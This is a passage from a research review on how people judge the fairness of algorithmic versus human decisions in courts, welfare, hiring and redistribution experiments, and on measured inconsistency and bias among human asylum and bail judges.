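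The men's answers complicate what seems to be good evidence that women use algorithms to avoid men's prejudice. Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human was a woman. Their shifts were smaller and could be chance, and Pethig and Kroenung concentrate on the women. However, the margins of error are too wide to show that women reacted more strongly than men in any of the three experiments. The results therefore also fit the simpler explanation that people of either sex are a little wary of an evaluator of the other sex.

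Two of the results for women are also statistically fragile. In the imagined job application, the first 119 women showed a 13-point difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers disclose that they then recruited 200 more participants. Adding people after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. The result for the role within the company was only just significant (*p* = 0.0498). Still, all three experiments found a difference in the same direction.

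These results do not show that women in general prefer algorithms more than men do. Men chose the algorithm somewhat more often than women when the bonus was real. Men and women hardly differed for the imagined job, and women leaned towards the algorithm slightly more than men for the role within the company. Bosri and colleagues found no difference in how acceptable men and women thought algorithms were for decisions about prison sentences, mortgages, hiring or insurance.

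Participants in the bonus experiment also knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. Pethig and Kroenung based their questionnaire on one from Austria's public employment service, whose algorithm predicted that unemployed women had lower chances of finding work than men with the same characteristics. If that algorithm had decided the bonus, a woman matched with an otherwise identical man would have lost to him. She might have a sound reason to avoid a male evaluator, but she couldn't infer from it how the algorithm would treat her.

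Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, found a similar pattern for race and policing. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper with the same kind of design, describes a mock news story about a city that must stop drivers running a red light at a dangerous junction, using either police officers or a camera. In Miller and Keiser's experiment, Black respondents were more likely to rate the camera as fairer than an officer if they saw a picture of local police officers who did not reflect the community's racial make-up. White respondents' ratings did not differ.

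Black respondents had good grounds for this judgement. A red-light camera photographs every car that crosses the line, whoever is driving, while an officer decides whom to stop. Someone still chooses which junctions get a camera, but prejudice against a particular driver can no longer affect who is caught. It is much less clear that a risk score keeps prejudice out when it counts earlier arrests.

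### Judges who use AI

Courts should be a favourable setting for the hypothesis. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. The researchers recruited 1,800 Americans online, about a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third White. Half read about a judge setting bail and half about a judge passing sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both. Participants then rated how fair the process was from 1 to 5.

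| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: Black participants | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Bail: Hispanic participants | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Bail: White participants | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing: Black participants | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Sentencing: Hispanic participants | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Sentencing: White participants | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Every group gave its highest average rating to the judge who used no AI. Black participants marked down the judge who relied entirely on AI more than the other groups did for bail, but least for sentencing. Fear of prejudice does not explain this reversal well, because a biased judge could do harm in either decision. Across bail and sentencing combined, the groups did not differ significantly in their reactions to AI.

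Fine and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. The averages don't support this, since Black participants rated judges who combined expertise with AI slightly lower than White participants did, for both bail and sentencing. Black participants did rate judges higher overall, but this was also true when the judge used no AI, so hope that AI would reduce bias can't fully explain the difference. Most of the questions behind these scores were about judges in general, so the scores could not vary much with the judge in the story.

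The clearest racial difference concerned trust in the tools themselves. Participants who thought that judges trusted AI tended to trust it more, and this link was much stronger among Black participants than among White ones. Black participants reported less trust in AI than White participants when both thought judges had little trust in it, and more when both thought judges trusted it a great deal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Black Americans turn to AI because they distrust judges, since people who distrust judges should give little weight to their approval. But the researchers measured both beliefs without varying either, so the link may arise because people who trust AI assume that judges do too.

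Bosri and colleagues found that respondents who said they belonged to a minority group considered algorithms less acceptable for prison sentences than other respondents did, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.045) and the researchers compared respondents by gender, minority status and experience in machine learning for two kinds of decision-maker across four decisions. One or two such results would probably turn up by chance. For mortgages, hiring and insurance, minority and other respondents did not differ significantly.

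The RAND survey in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) likewise found only very small differences between minority and majority respondents in their views on bias. Minority and majority Americans seem to judge algorithms in much the same way when they are given no reason to distrust the human decision-maker.

### Distrusting humans and machines alike

One reason for these weak results is that experience of prejudice can lead people to opposite conclusions about AI. A researcher quoted by the news organisation Capital B said that some respondents to a Pew survey about AI in hiring saw AI as more neutral because they had been victims of racial discrimination themselves. Some of those who would not want to apply to an employer that used AI said that AI had biases programmed into it and could only reflect the society that produced it.

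Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI*, studied the second attitude in healthcare, focusing on Black Americans. They measured group-based medical mistrust, the suspicion that doctors and hospitals treat one's own group badly. People with high mistrust tended to distrust the AI as well as the physician. Their mistrust removed the physician's advantage without giving the AI one. That could also explain why Black participants in Bigman and colleagues' first experiment moved only to the middle of the scale.

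It is reasonable to distrust both the human and the algorithm if the same institution employs one and runs the other. Black adults in *Promise or Peril* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) pointed out that patients would have to trust healthcare providers to use AI equitably. Likewise, a defendant who thinks a court is prejudiced has little reason to expect it to buy a fair algorithm or use one fairly.

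Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, tested the hypothesis more directly, by measuring people's experiences and beliefs instead of inferring them from race or sex. They surveyed 488 Germans, sampled to match the population by age, gender and education. Respondents read about a tenant and a landlord who take a dispute to court, where a generative AI tool mediates without a human judge. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the benefits of using AI this way outweigh the risks. The average was 3.28, slightly favouring the benefits.

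Kieslich and colleagues also asked people how often they had, for example, received worse service or been treated with less respect than others, and whether they thought German courts were fair, unbiased and trustworthy. They then estimated how each factor was associated with acceptance while holding the others constant. Neither experience of discrimination nor distrust of the courts predicted acceptance of AI for either mediation or legal advice.

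The estimates are precise enough to rule out that distrust of German courts makes people much more accepting of AI. People with the lowest opinion of the courts accept AI slightly less than people with the highest opinion, on the best estimate. Given the margin of error, they could accept it more by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, but probably not by much more than that. The estimate for discrimination is less precise, and people who experience it very often could accept AI by up to 0.4 points more than people who never do.

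These results have limits too. The average respondent reported discrimination only "seldom", so the survey probably included few people who face it constantly. A tenancy dispute also does little to bring prejudice to mind. Finally, the analysis controlled for how fair people thought AI was. If mistreatment by officials leads people to see AI as fairer and therefore accept it, the analysis would attribute their acceptance to their view of AI, not to the mistreatment.

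Perceived fairness of AI was by far the best predictor of acceptance. People who thought AI recommendations were trustworthy, fair and unbiased were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, whatever they thought of the courts. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) also describes a divided public, with one group expecting humans to perform better and another expecting algorithms to. A high opinion of machines may matter more than a low opinion of humans, and people can hold one without the other.

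### Welfare claimants

Welfare claimants have a lot to lose from a bad decision, and many have dealt with the officials an algorithm would replace. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide welfare claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The scenarios varied in how much time the AI saved and how many more valid claims it wrongly rejected. In the American version, a public servant took eight weeks, and the AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections.

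Welfare claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 points in the United Kingdom. They were more reluctant on average for all 36 combinations of speed and error in the American survey and all 20 in the British one, though for some combinations the gap was tiny. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), the published version with 3,249 participants, reports the same difference. The difference is small, but it appeared in two countries without any mention of prejudice, which makes it more stable than the racial differences in Bigman and colleagues' experiments.

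Nearly all the combinations involved an AI that made more mistakes than the public servant, so this is mostly not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Claimants would suffer those mistakes. They would also gain most from a faster decision, but someone who depends on a benefit may prefer a longer wait to a higher risk of losing it. In the British survey, Dong and colleagues included an AI that matched public servants in speed and accuracy, and participants as a whole still leaned slightly towards the human, with an average of 45.4.

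Non-claimants overestimate how favourably claimants view the AI. Dong and colleagues asked some non-claimants to answer as if they were claimants, and in the United States their answers were 6.4 points too favourable to the AI. The real gap between the groups was 5.9 points, so these non-claimants had in effect assumed that claimants thought as they did. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably help. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

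This affects how to read any survey of the general public. Only about a fifth of the representative American sample were claimants, so the average mostly reflects the views of people the system would never assess. The problem is likely to be worse for bail and parole, where the people who face the decision are a much smaller share of the population. Comparing respondents by race or sex does not solve it, because most respondents in any group are not awaiting trial.

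### Age, education, politics, expertise and country

Evidence on other characteristics is thin and often inconsistent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* concludes that the effects of characteristics such as age, gender and education vary with the social context and the type of AI. In the German survey, for example, several associations appeared for legal advice from AI but not for mediation by AI.

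Older Germans were slightly more likely to think that the benefits of AI legal advice outweighed the risks, contrary to the usual picture of older people as wary of technology. A 50-year age difference corresponded to about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. People at the right end of the political scale were also about half a point more accepting than those at the left end. Neither age nor politics significantly predicted acceptance of AI mediation, where the AI takes the judge's place. Because these results describe Germans on a left–right scale, they may not apply to supporters of American parties.

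Compared with people with the least education, those with a medium level were modestly more favourable to AI legal advice, and those with a high level were modestly more favourable to AI mediation. Qin and colleagues found that aversion is stronger in countries with high education. Both results can hold because well-educated people can be the most accepting group within a country that is more sceptical overall than its neighbours.

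Pethig and Kroenung, reviewing 17 earlier studies, note that experts in a field tend to rely less on algorithms than lay people do. The effect of knowing about AI is less clear. Bosri and colleagues found that people who work in machine learning were more accepting of algorithms for medical insurance but not for the other three decisions, though only about two dozen of them answered each scenario. Treyger and colleagues found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical about their future. In Germany, neither knowledge of AI nor frequent use of it predicted acceptance of algorithms in legal disputes.

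Comparisons between countries are rarer still. About 28% of the studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* were on the United States, and only about 10% compared several countries. Researchers who study two countries also often change the questions between them. Dong and colleagues found that Americans would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy to get a decision a week sooner, and Britons a loss of 5 points. The American survey described a normal wait of eight weeks and the British one a wait of four, so a week was an eighth of the wait in the American survey and a quarter in the British one. In both countries, people would give up about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for each 1% of waiting time saved.

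## What makes people trust or distrust an automated decision

People who prefer an algorithm often say it has no prejudices, while those who prefer a human often say a human will listen. These are predictions about how a decision-maker will behave. Once the decision arrives, people also react to whether it favored them and whether anyone explained it. Chugunova and Luhan's redistribution experiment measured attitudes before and after the decision and got different results.

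### Choosing before the decision and rating it afterwards

The experiment had 212 participants, nearly all of them students, from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. They earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in grids of digits within a time limit) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired them and showed them what each partner had earned. For each kind of token, a decision-maker could leave the earnings alone, split them equally or give them all to one partner. Nobody yet knew how much money each kind of token was worth, so nobody could work out which division would pay best.

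Both partners said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide, and any disagreement was settled at random. The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. To build the algorithm, the researchers had asked 506 people in the United Kingdom and Germany how they would divide the tokens, and turned the answers into probabilities. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those people left the tokens alone and 22% split them, so the algorithm made each choice with the same probability. The researchers told participants that the algorithm applied patterns from a survey of several hundred people, but not that it chose at random using these probabilities.

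Each participant did this with six partners, and participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time. They saw the decisions only after their last choice, then rated them for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each factor changed a participant's ratings when the others, including the number of tokens gained or lost, stayed the same.

| | Satisfaction | Fairness |
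|---|---|---|
| Decision followed no consistent principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |
| Participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| A human made the decision | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Participant got the type of decision-maker they had chosen | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Participants therefore tended to choose the algorithm but then rated its decisions slightly lower than a human's. The effect on fairness is borderline significant, and the effects in the last row could easily be due to chance.

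Part of the explanation is that the algorithm performed worse than people had reason to expect. It drew lots separately for each kind of token, so its three decisions for a pair did not always fit together. About 13% of its divisions followed no recognisable principle, such as equal shares or letting people keep what they had worked for, compared with 3% of human divisions. Each unprincipled division lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points, so the algorithm's higher rate of them would lower its average rating by about 0.14 points, on top of the 0.24 in the table. Participants lowered their ratings equally for inconsistency in humans and algorithms, which is evidence against the idea that people are especially unforgiving of machines.

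The remaining quarter-point is harder to explain, but Chugunova and Luhan speculate that people care about the intentions behind a decision, which an algorithm lacks. Whatever the reason, a welfare office could poll claimants, find that most favour an algorithm, and still see satisfaction fall after introducing it, even if payments stayed the same.

The 64% may also partly reflect a preference for pooled judgement rather than for machines, since participants were choosing between one stranger's judgement and the combined judgement of several hundred people. People who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which counts a little against this explanation, but ruling it out would have required a third option, such as a panel of humans.

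### Expecting the machine to be impartial

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the algorithm mainly for its impartiality, and they designed their experiment to test this. Everyone first chose their favourite of two paintings, a standard way for psychologists to create groups that have nothing else in common. In some sessions, the partners and the human decision-maker learned one another's choices, so the human, unlike the algorithm, could favour whoever shared their taste.

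Participants chose the algorithm about equally often whether the human knew about the paintings (63.9%) or not (63.3%). The share was also similar among those who stood to lose from favouritism (64.6%) and those who stood to gain (63.4%). Participants had noticed the danger of favouritism, because revealing the paintings lowered their later ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about a third of a point, but they didn't use the algorithm to avoid it.

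Taste in paintings is a weak substitute for race or sex, and a participant could reasonably doubt that anyone would cheat them over it. The human decision-makers showed no sign of favouring their own group, although there were only about 20 of them.

Information about real inequality has more effect. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, describes an experiment by Ludwig and colleagues (2024) with 298 members of the German public and 267 Bavarian judges. Reading about unequal sentencing made the public more willing to accept AI in sentencing. The judges, who already knew about the inequality and were much more sceptical of AI, did not change their minds. As in Bigman and colleagues' hospital experiments, people seem to have responded to a human failing they had just been told about.

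How impartial people think a machine is depends largely on what they think of the human it would replace. Pethig and Kroenung's participants tended to change their view of how objective an algorithm was, compared with a manager, when only the manager's sex changed. The algorithm itself also matters. Chugunova and Luhan cite a study by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) in which people became more willing to choose a hiring algorithm when it no longer used information about gender.

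Impartiality rules out one kind of unfairness, since a program that has never met a defendant cannot dislike him. This helps someone whose judge would otherwise be prejudiced, but is of little use to anyone else. Impartiality also doesn't guarantee consistency. The redistribution algorithm had no favourites, but it drew lots, so two pairs with identical earnings could get different divisions. Removing gender is an equally unreliable sign of fairness, because a risk score that ignores sex can overstate the risk that women pose.

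### The same work under two names

The experiments below kept the work the same and changed only whether people were told a human or a machine had done it. Attributing the work to a machine either lowered people's opinion of it or made no difference. If people generally thought machines were fairer, they should have rated a decision more highly when they believed a machine made it.

Harašta and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Sargeant describes, gave 75 Czech lawyers and law students two versions of a legal document, one brief and one detailed. People had written both, but the researchers labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human, and swapped the labels for a second group. Documents averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Among participants who scored the two documents differently for correctness, 35 gave the higher mark to the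 "human" document and 7 to the "AI" one. The label affected these ratings even though correctness doesn't depend on who wrote a document and the readers had the training to check it.

Schneiders and colleagues (2025) compared legal advice from a lawyer with advice from a language model in three experiments with 288 people. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who knew it showed no significant preference for either.

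This penalty is not universal. Flanagan and colleagues (2025) asked 2,246 Kenyans about a judge who relied on legal analysis from either a human clerk or an AI. Participants saw the judge's decision as about equally legitimate in both cases. Sargeant suggests that British respondents' more negative reactions may depend on their institutions, how much they already trust those institutions, or how researchers asked the questions.

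All of these participants were judging documents or imaginary cases. The best evidence on a real decision comes from a field experiment at a German university, where students rank possible coursework topics and receive one of them. In *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues had lecturers in 39 courses allocate topics by the same procedure. Some lecturers told their students that they had made the allocation themselves, and others said that an AI had. Among the 329 students in the final sample, what they were told made no apparent difference to perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage.

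The researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence that there is no effect, rather than just failing to find one. They kept recruiting until the data favoured one answer by at least three to one, a fairly low threshold. They assigned whole courses to each version, so the number of independent comparisons was closer to 39 than to 329, and they could have missed a small effect. The result may not apply to courts, because matching students to topics from ranked lists leaves little for human judgement to add, and a student who gets a dull topic loses much less than a defendant who goes to jail.

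In these experiments, the name attached to the work is no guide to its quality, because the researchers made the work identical. Outside the experiments, the name can be a reasonable clue. A lawyer who has seen AI invent court cases has grounds to read an AI's document more suspiciously, as long as they still judge it on its contents.

### Being heard

Experiments on British tribunals show more clearly what people fear losing, because a human judge makes the decision whether or not AI is involved. In *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked people sampled to resemble the UK population to read about a case in the Social Entitlement Chamber, which hears welfare benefit appeals. In one experiment (1,186 people), some participants read that AI had summarised the case file. In another (1,242 people), some read that AI had recorded and summarised the hearing. Sargeant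 gives the shares who agreed that the process let the judge make an informed decision and that it ensured fairness.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of papers: informed decision (strongly agree) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summary of papers: fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summary of hearing: informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Summary of hearing: fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Agreement fell on every question, including those about dignity, privacy and transparency. The two fairness figures are far apart even without AI, so the sizes of the two drops aren't comparable.

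The AI made no decisions, so fear of a prejudiced machine is a poor explanation for these results. In their own words, participants often described the summaries as shortcuts that a judge should not take, and as a threat to dignity, careful consideration and voice. Voice is the chance to present one's case to the decision-maker, and it is central to research on procedural justice. Some participants also suspected that the government could use the tool to manipulate cases.

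Participants may have compared the AI with an ideal judge who reads every page, but a real judge with a long file and many hearings may skim it. Still, the worry that a summary will leave something out is sensible. The Home Office tested one tool that used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to summarise asylum interviews, and another for searching information about countries. The interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Sargeant reports that about 9% of the tools' outputs were inaccurate, though newer models may do better. The Home Office had too few cases to check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups, and it is unclear how much a hurried human would have missed.

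People might want to be heard because they think a listener will make a better decision, or because listening shows respect. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found evidence for the first reason. In two experiments, people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human one. Holding a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap, as did making its decisions easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come mainly from a belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether people could speak their mind before an AI or whether it would understand their point of view. If so, good evidence about accuracy should be able to change many people's preferences.

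However, people can object to an automated decision even when it favours them. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) cites scenario experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) in which job applicants feared that AI would overlook what was distinctive about them. They considered selection by AI less fair whether it accepted or rejected them.

A human reviewer seems to calm some of these fears. In a study of note-taking in social care that Sargeant describes, people ranked AI-written notes lowest for procedural fairness when nobody checked them. When a person checked them, trust was about as high as for human-written notes. An official could use this finding to make a system acceptable, but people can find a reviewer reassuring without knowing whether the reviewer catches any mistakes.

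The wish to be heard is a good guide to fairness when a form leaves out something that should affect the decision. A defendant may have missed a hearing because he was in hospital, but a points table that only counts missed hearings doesn't record the reason. A judge who listens could take it into account. But a judge who meets the defendant also hears his accent and sees his clothes and face, which should not count. The defendant may leave feeling heard without knowing which of these things influenced the decision.

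### Winning and losing

People may call a procedure fair simply because they like the result. In the study by Esch and colleagues, the students who were happiest with their topics rated the allocation much higher for fairness and trust. But the researchers could not assign happiness at random, so some students may have disliked their topic because they already disliked the procedure.

Chugunova and Luhan measured gains and losses directly and found that losing tokens lowered fairness ratings by 0.90 points, nearly four times the effect of having a human decide. Gaining more tokens made participants more satisfied but did not raise their fairness ratings, and inconsistent decisions lowered those ratings more than losses did. Participants also accepted divisions that differed from what they had called fair, provided the division followed some principle, so their judgement partly reflected how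 consistent and principled the decision actually was.

Self-interest may also have guided the choice of decision-maker, but people do not always correctly predict who will favour them. Participants who had earned more than their partners through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they expected a person to recognise merit. However, the human decision-makers split tokens equally more often than the algorithm did, so choosing a human made high earners more likely to lose some of their earnings.

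A fair procedure can make an unfavorable decision easier to accept, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Esch and colleagues tried to produce this effect by telling some students that the allocation process was fair. This had no apparent effect on any of the ratings, whether students thought a lecturer or an AI had made the decision. Officials probably cannot earn trust just by announcing that a system is fair.

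One person's result is very weak evidence about fairness. Suppose a judge releases 90% of the harmless defendants from one group and 60% from another. Most harmless defendants in both groups go home, and if they go by their own results, most will say the judge was fair. Yet a harmless member of the second group is four times as likely to be jailed. Nobody can see this difference from a single case, and a satisfaction survey could easily miss it too.

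### Explanations and appeals

Explanations increase trust more than assurances do. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest were given no explanation. The study's press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), reports that on seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

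Participants who received an explanation were also less inclined to appeal. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 with no explanation, 4.46 after an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 after an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, emotional confidence stayed below the middle of the scale and the intention to appeal stayed above it.

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. Chen and colleagues found instead that beliefs about accuracy mattered most, but they compared human judges with AI judges, while Claudy's study compared AI-assisted rulings with and without reasons. Participants in Claudy's study also reported for themselves whether they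 felt respected, so people who trusted the court for other reasons may have said that they did.

Explanations also improve how people rate decisions made by humans. Malin and colleagues collected 921 responses to imaginary job rejections, in which either a human recruiter or an AI had made the decision and the rejection letter either did or did not explain it. The explanation compared the applicant with other candidates on objective criteria. It improved ratings of the outcome, the process and the way the employer had treated the applicant, whether a human or an AI had decided. If an experiment compares a human who gives reasons with an algorithm that gives none, participants may therefore prefer the human because of the explanation rather than because they dislike algorithms.

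Explaining an automated decision does not always make people trust it. Esch and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kizilcec, who found that detailed information about a grading algorithm did not restore the trust of students whose grades were lower than they had expected.

Discouraging appeals, as in the Dublin study, is useful if the ruling is right but harmful if it is wrong. Researchers could test whether explanations help people tell right rulings from wrong ones by making some of the imaginary rulings mistaken and checking whether explanations discourage appeals only against the correct ones. A small American study by Hagan (2024) gives some reason for pessimism. According to Sargeant, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. They found its answers clear, specific and authoritative, and did not notice that some cited invented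 cases or sent people to organisations in the wrong jurisdiction.

Under European law, an explanation of an automated decision must do more than reassure. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company because of an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand how it used their data and to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result.

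Such an explanation can expose only some errors. Suppose a clerk wrongly records a second missed hearing for a defendant, which raises his failure-to-appear score on the Public Safety Assessment from 4 to 5. He could find the mistake if the explanation listed his missed hearings, but not if it only described how the tool works. He couldn't learn from either kind of explanation whether a missed hearing should count for two points, or whether people with a 5 really miss court more often than people with a 4. That would require the records of many other defendants. According to SmarterArticles, three German researchers similarly argue that the most popular methods for explaining AI decisions cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

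An appeal can go further, because someone has to look at the case again. Under an EU directive whose rules took effect on 20 November 2026, people whom a lender assessed using automated processing can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. The right is of little use if the reviewer simply approves what the software produced, which may happen. Lenders and courts could publish how often reviews change the result. That would be better evidence than whether people felt respected, although it would cover only the decisions they chose to contest.

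## How inconsistent and biased human judges and parole boards are

People who distrust human judges have good evidence for their view. In some American immigration courts, two judges in the same building have differed by more than 80 percentage points in how often they granted asylum to applicants from the same country. Bail judges in New York City released White defendants four to five percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants. There is weaker evidence that a single judge's decisions change over the course of a day, and the most famous study probably exaggerates the effect.

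### Measuring error without an answer key

If a judge refuses asylum, there is usually no way to find out later whether the applicant was really in danger. Bail decisions are slightly easier to check, because courts can observe the people they release. Researchers mostly get around the problem by comparing judges with one another, which is fair when cases are assigned to them at random. The New York study by Arnold and colleagues, for example, compares 268 judges across 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013.

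The design works only if chance decides which judge a defendant gets. In New York, a rota assigns judges to day and night shifts, and most people appear in court soon after their arrest, so lawyers and police officers can hardly choose the judge. But judges can ask for particular shifts, and defendants on a Saturday night may differ from those on a Tuesday morning, so the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same shift and weekday in the same month. They also found no clear sign that lenient judges got defendants with different charges or records.

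When two judges hear cases that are alike on average, the gap between their release rates is the minimum share of cases on which they disagree. If one releases 85% of defendants and the other releases 70%, they must disagree about at least 15% of cases. They may disagree about many more, since each could jail people the other would free, and those disagreements cancel out in the release rates.

The last step accounts for the people in jail, whose conduct if released is unknown. If one judge released everybody, the share of her defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be the true rate for all defendants. No judge releases everybody, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Their preferred estimate is that 34.6% of White defendants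 and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if everyone were released. Other ways of drawing the line give figures as low as 31.9% and 39.4%.

Unlike simpler versions, this method does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order, but it depends on the line continuing as expected beyond the most lenient judges.

Judges can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about whether it justifies jail, so leniency alone doesn't show that a judge is mistaken. In New York, misconduct among released defendants tended to rise with a judge's leniency, as we would expect if lenient judges simply accept more risk. If two judges release the same share of similar defendants but the rates of misconduct among those released differ, that is better evidence of a mistake, because one judge must be worse at telling who is risky.

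Even then, the judge may have had a different goal from the one the study measured. New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of missing court, but the study's main measure also counts rearrests. A judge who followed the law exactly could therefore do worse on that measure than one who ignored the law.

### Asylum judges

No later outcome shows whether an asylum decision was correct, so researchers can only compare grant rates. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. Each court assigned nearly all its cases to judges at random. The table covers the four largest courts and compares judges who heard at least 50 applicants of the nationality shown.

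| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Court average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Chance differences in the cases assigned to each judge cannot explain gaps like these. The two Los Angeles judges, for example, decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases, and the two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices.

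Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that an unusual grant rate does not prove that a judge is wrong, since a generous judge may be the only fair one in a harsh court. But the two Miami judges would have disagreed about at least 83% of similar Colombian cases. If each case has one right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 83%. At least one of them was therefore wrong more than 40% of the time, although we can't tell which.

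Most applicants did not face such extreme judges, and the highest and lowest rates in a court with 20 or 30 judges exaggerate the typical difference between them. Still, half of the Miami judges granted Colombian claims at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average. The same was true of 45% of Los Angeles judges in Chinese cases, but only 14% of New York judges in Albanian cases.

Newer figures still show large gaps between asylum judges. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an undated report from a research organisation that collects American government records, reports a median gap of over 56 percentage points between judges on the same court. Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* gives TRAC's results for the six years to September 2024, when judges' denial rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3% to 91.6%. Raw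 ranges like this may partly reflect differences in the applicants each judge saw.

Judges in Switzerland seem to be much more consistent, though still not fully so. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig, in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* (2025), describe two men from Guinea who appealed against refusals of asylum in 2007. Both said they had fled political persecution, and neither had identity papers. The same three judges heard both appeals, about six weeks apart. They rejected the first, when a centre-right judge presided, and sent the second back for reconsideration, when a centrist presided.

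The Swiss court does not publish individual votes, so Hangartner and colleagues estimated each judge's leanings from 1,739 appeals filed in 2007. They could do this because software assigned about 30 judges to constantly changing panels of three. Deciding alone, the strictest judge would have granted about 4.6% of comparable appeals and the most lenient 34.7%. Politics accounts for part of this difference. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have granted 4.8% on average, and Social Democrats 20.3%.

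Sitting in panels reduced these differences. Hangartner and colleagues estimate that another panel would have decided 8.4% of the cases differently, compared with 10.3% if the chair had always had the final word. Both figures are based on the assumption that judges agree about which appeals are stronger and disagree only about how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If judges' views of the merits had nothing in common, the figure for panels would be 26.9%. The researchers think the true figure is closer to 8.4%, which is reasonable, since judges probably agree to some extent about which appeals are stronger.

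Even 8.4% is substantial, because most appeals fail whichever panel hears them. Half of the 8.4% would be appeals that succeeded but would have failed before another panel. If panels grant about 13% of appeals, roughly the average rate the judges preferred, those would make up 4.2 of every 13 successful appeals, or nearly a third.

### The same judge at different times

A judge can also be inconsistent with herself. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost or when the weather was hotter, and another in which they were more lenient towards defendants whose birthday it was. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that judges can be prone to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. A judge who has just granted several requests may feel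 that it is time for a refusal, even though the order of the cases has no bearing on their merits.

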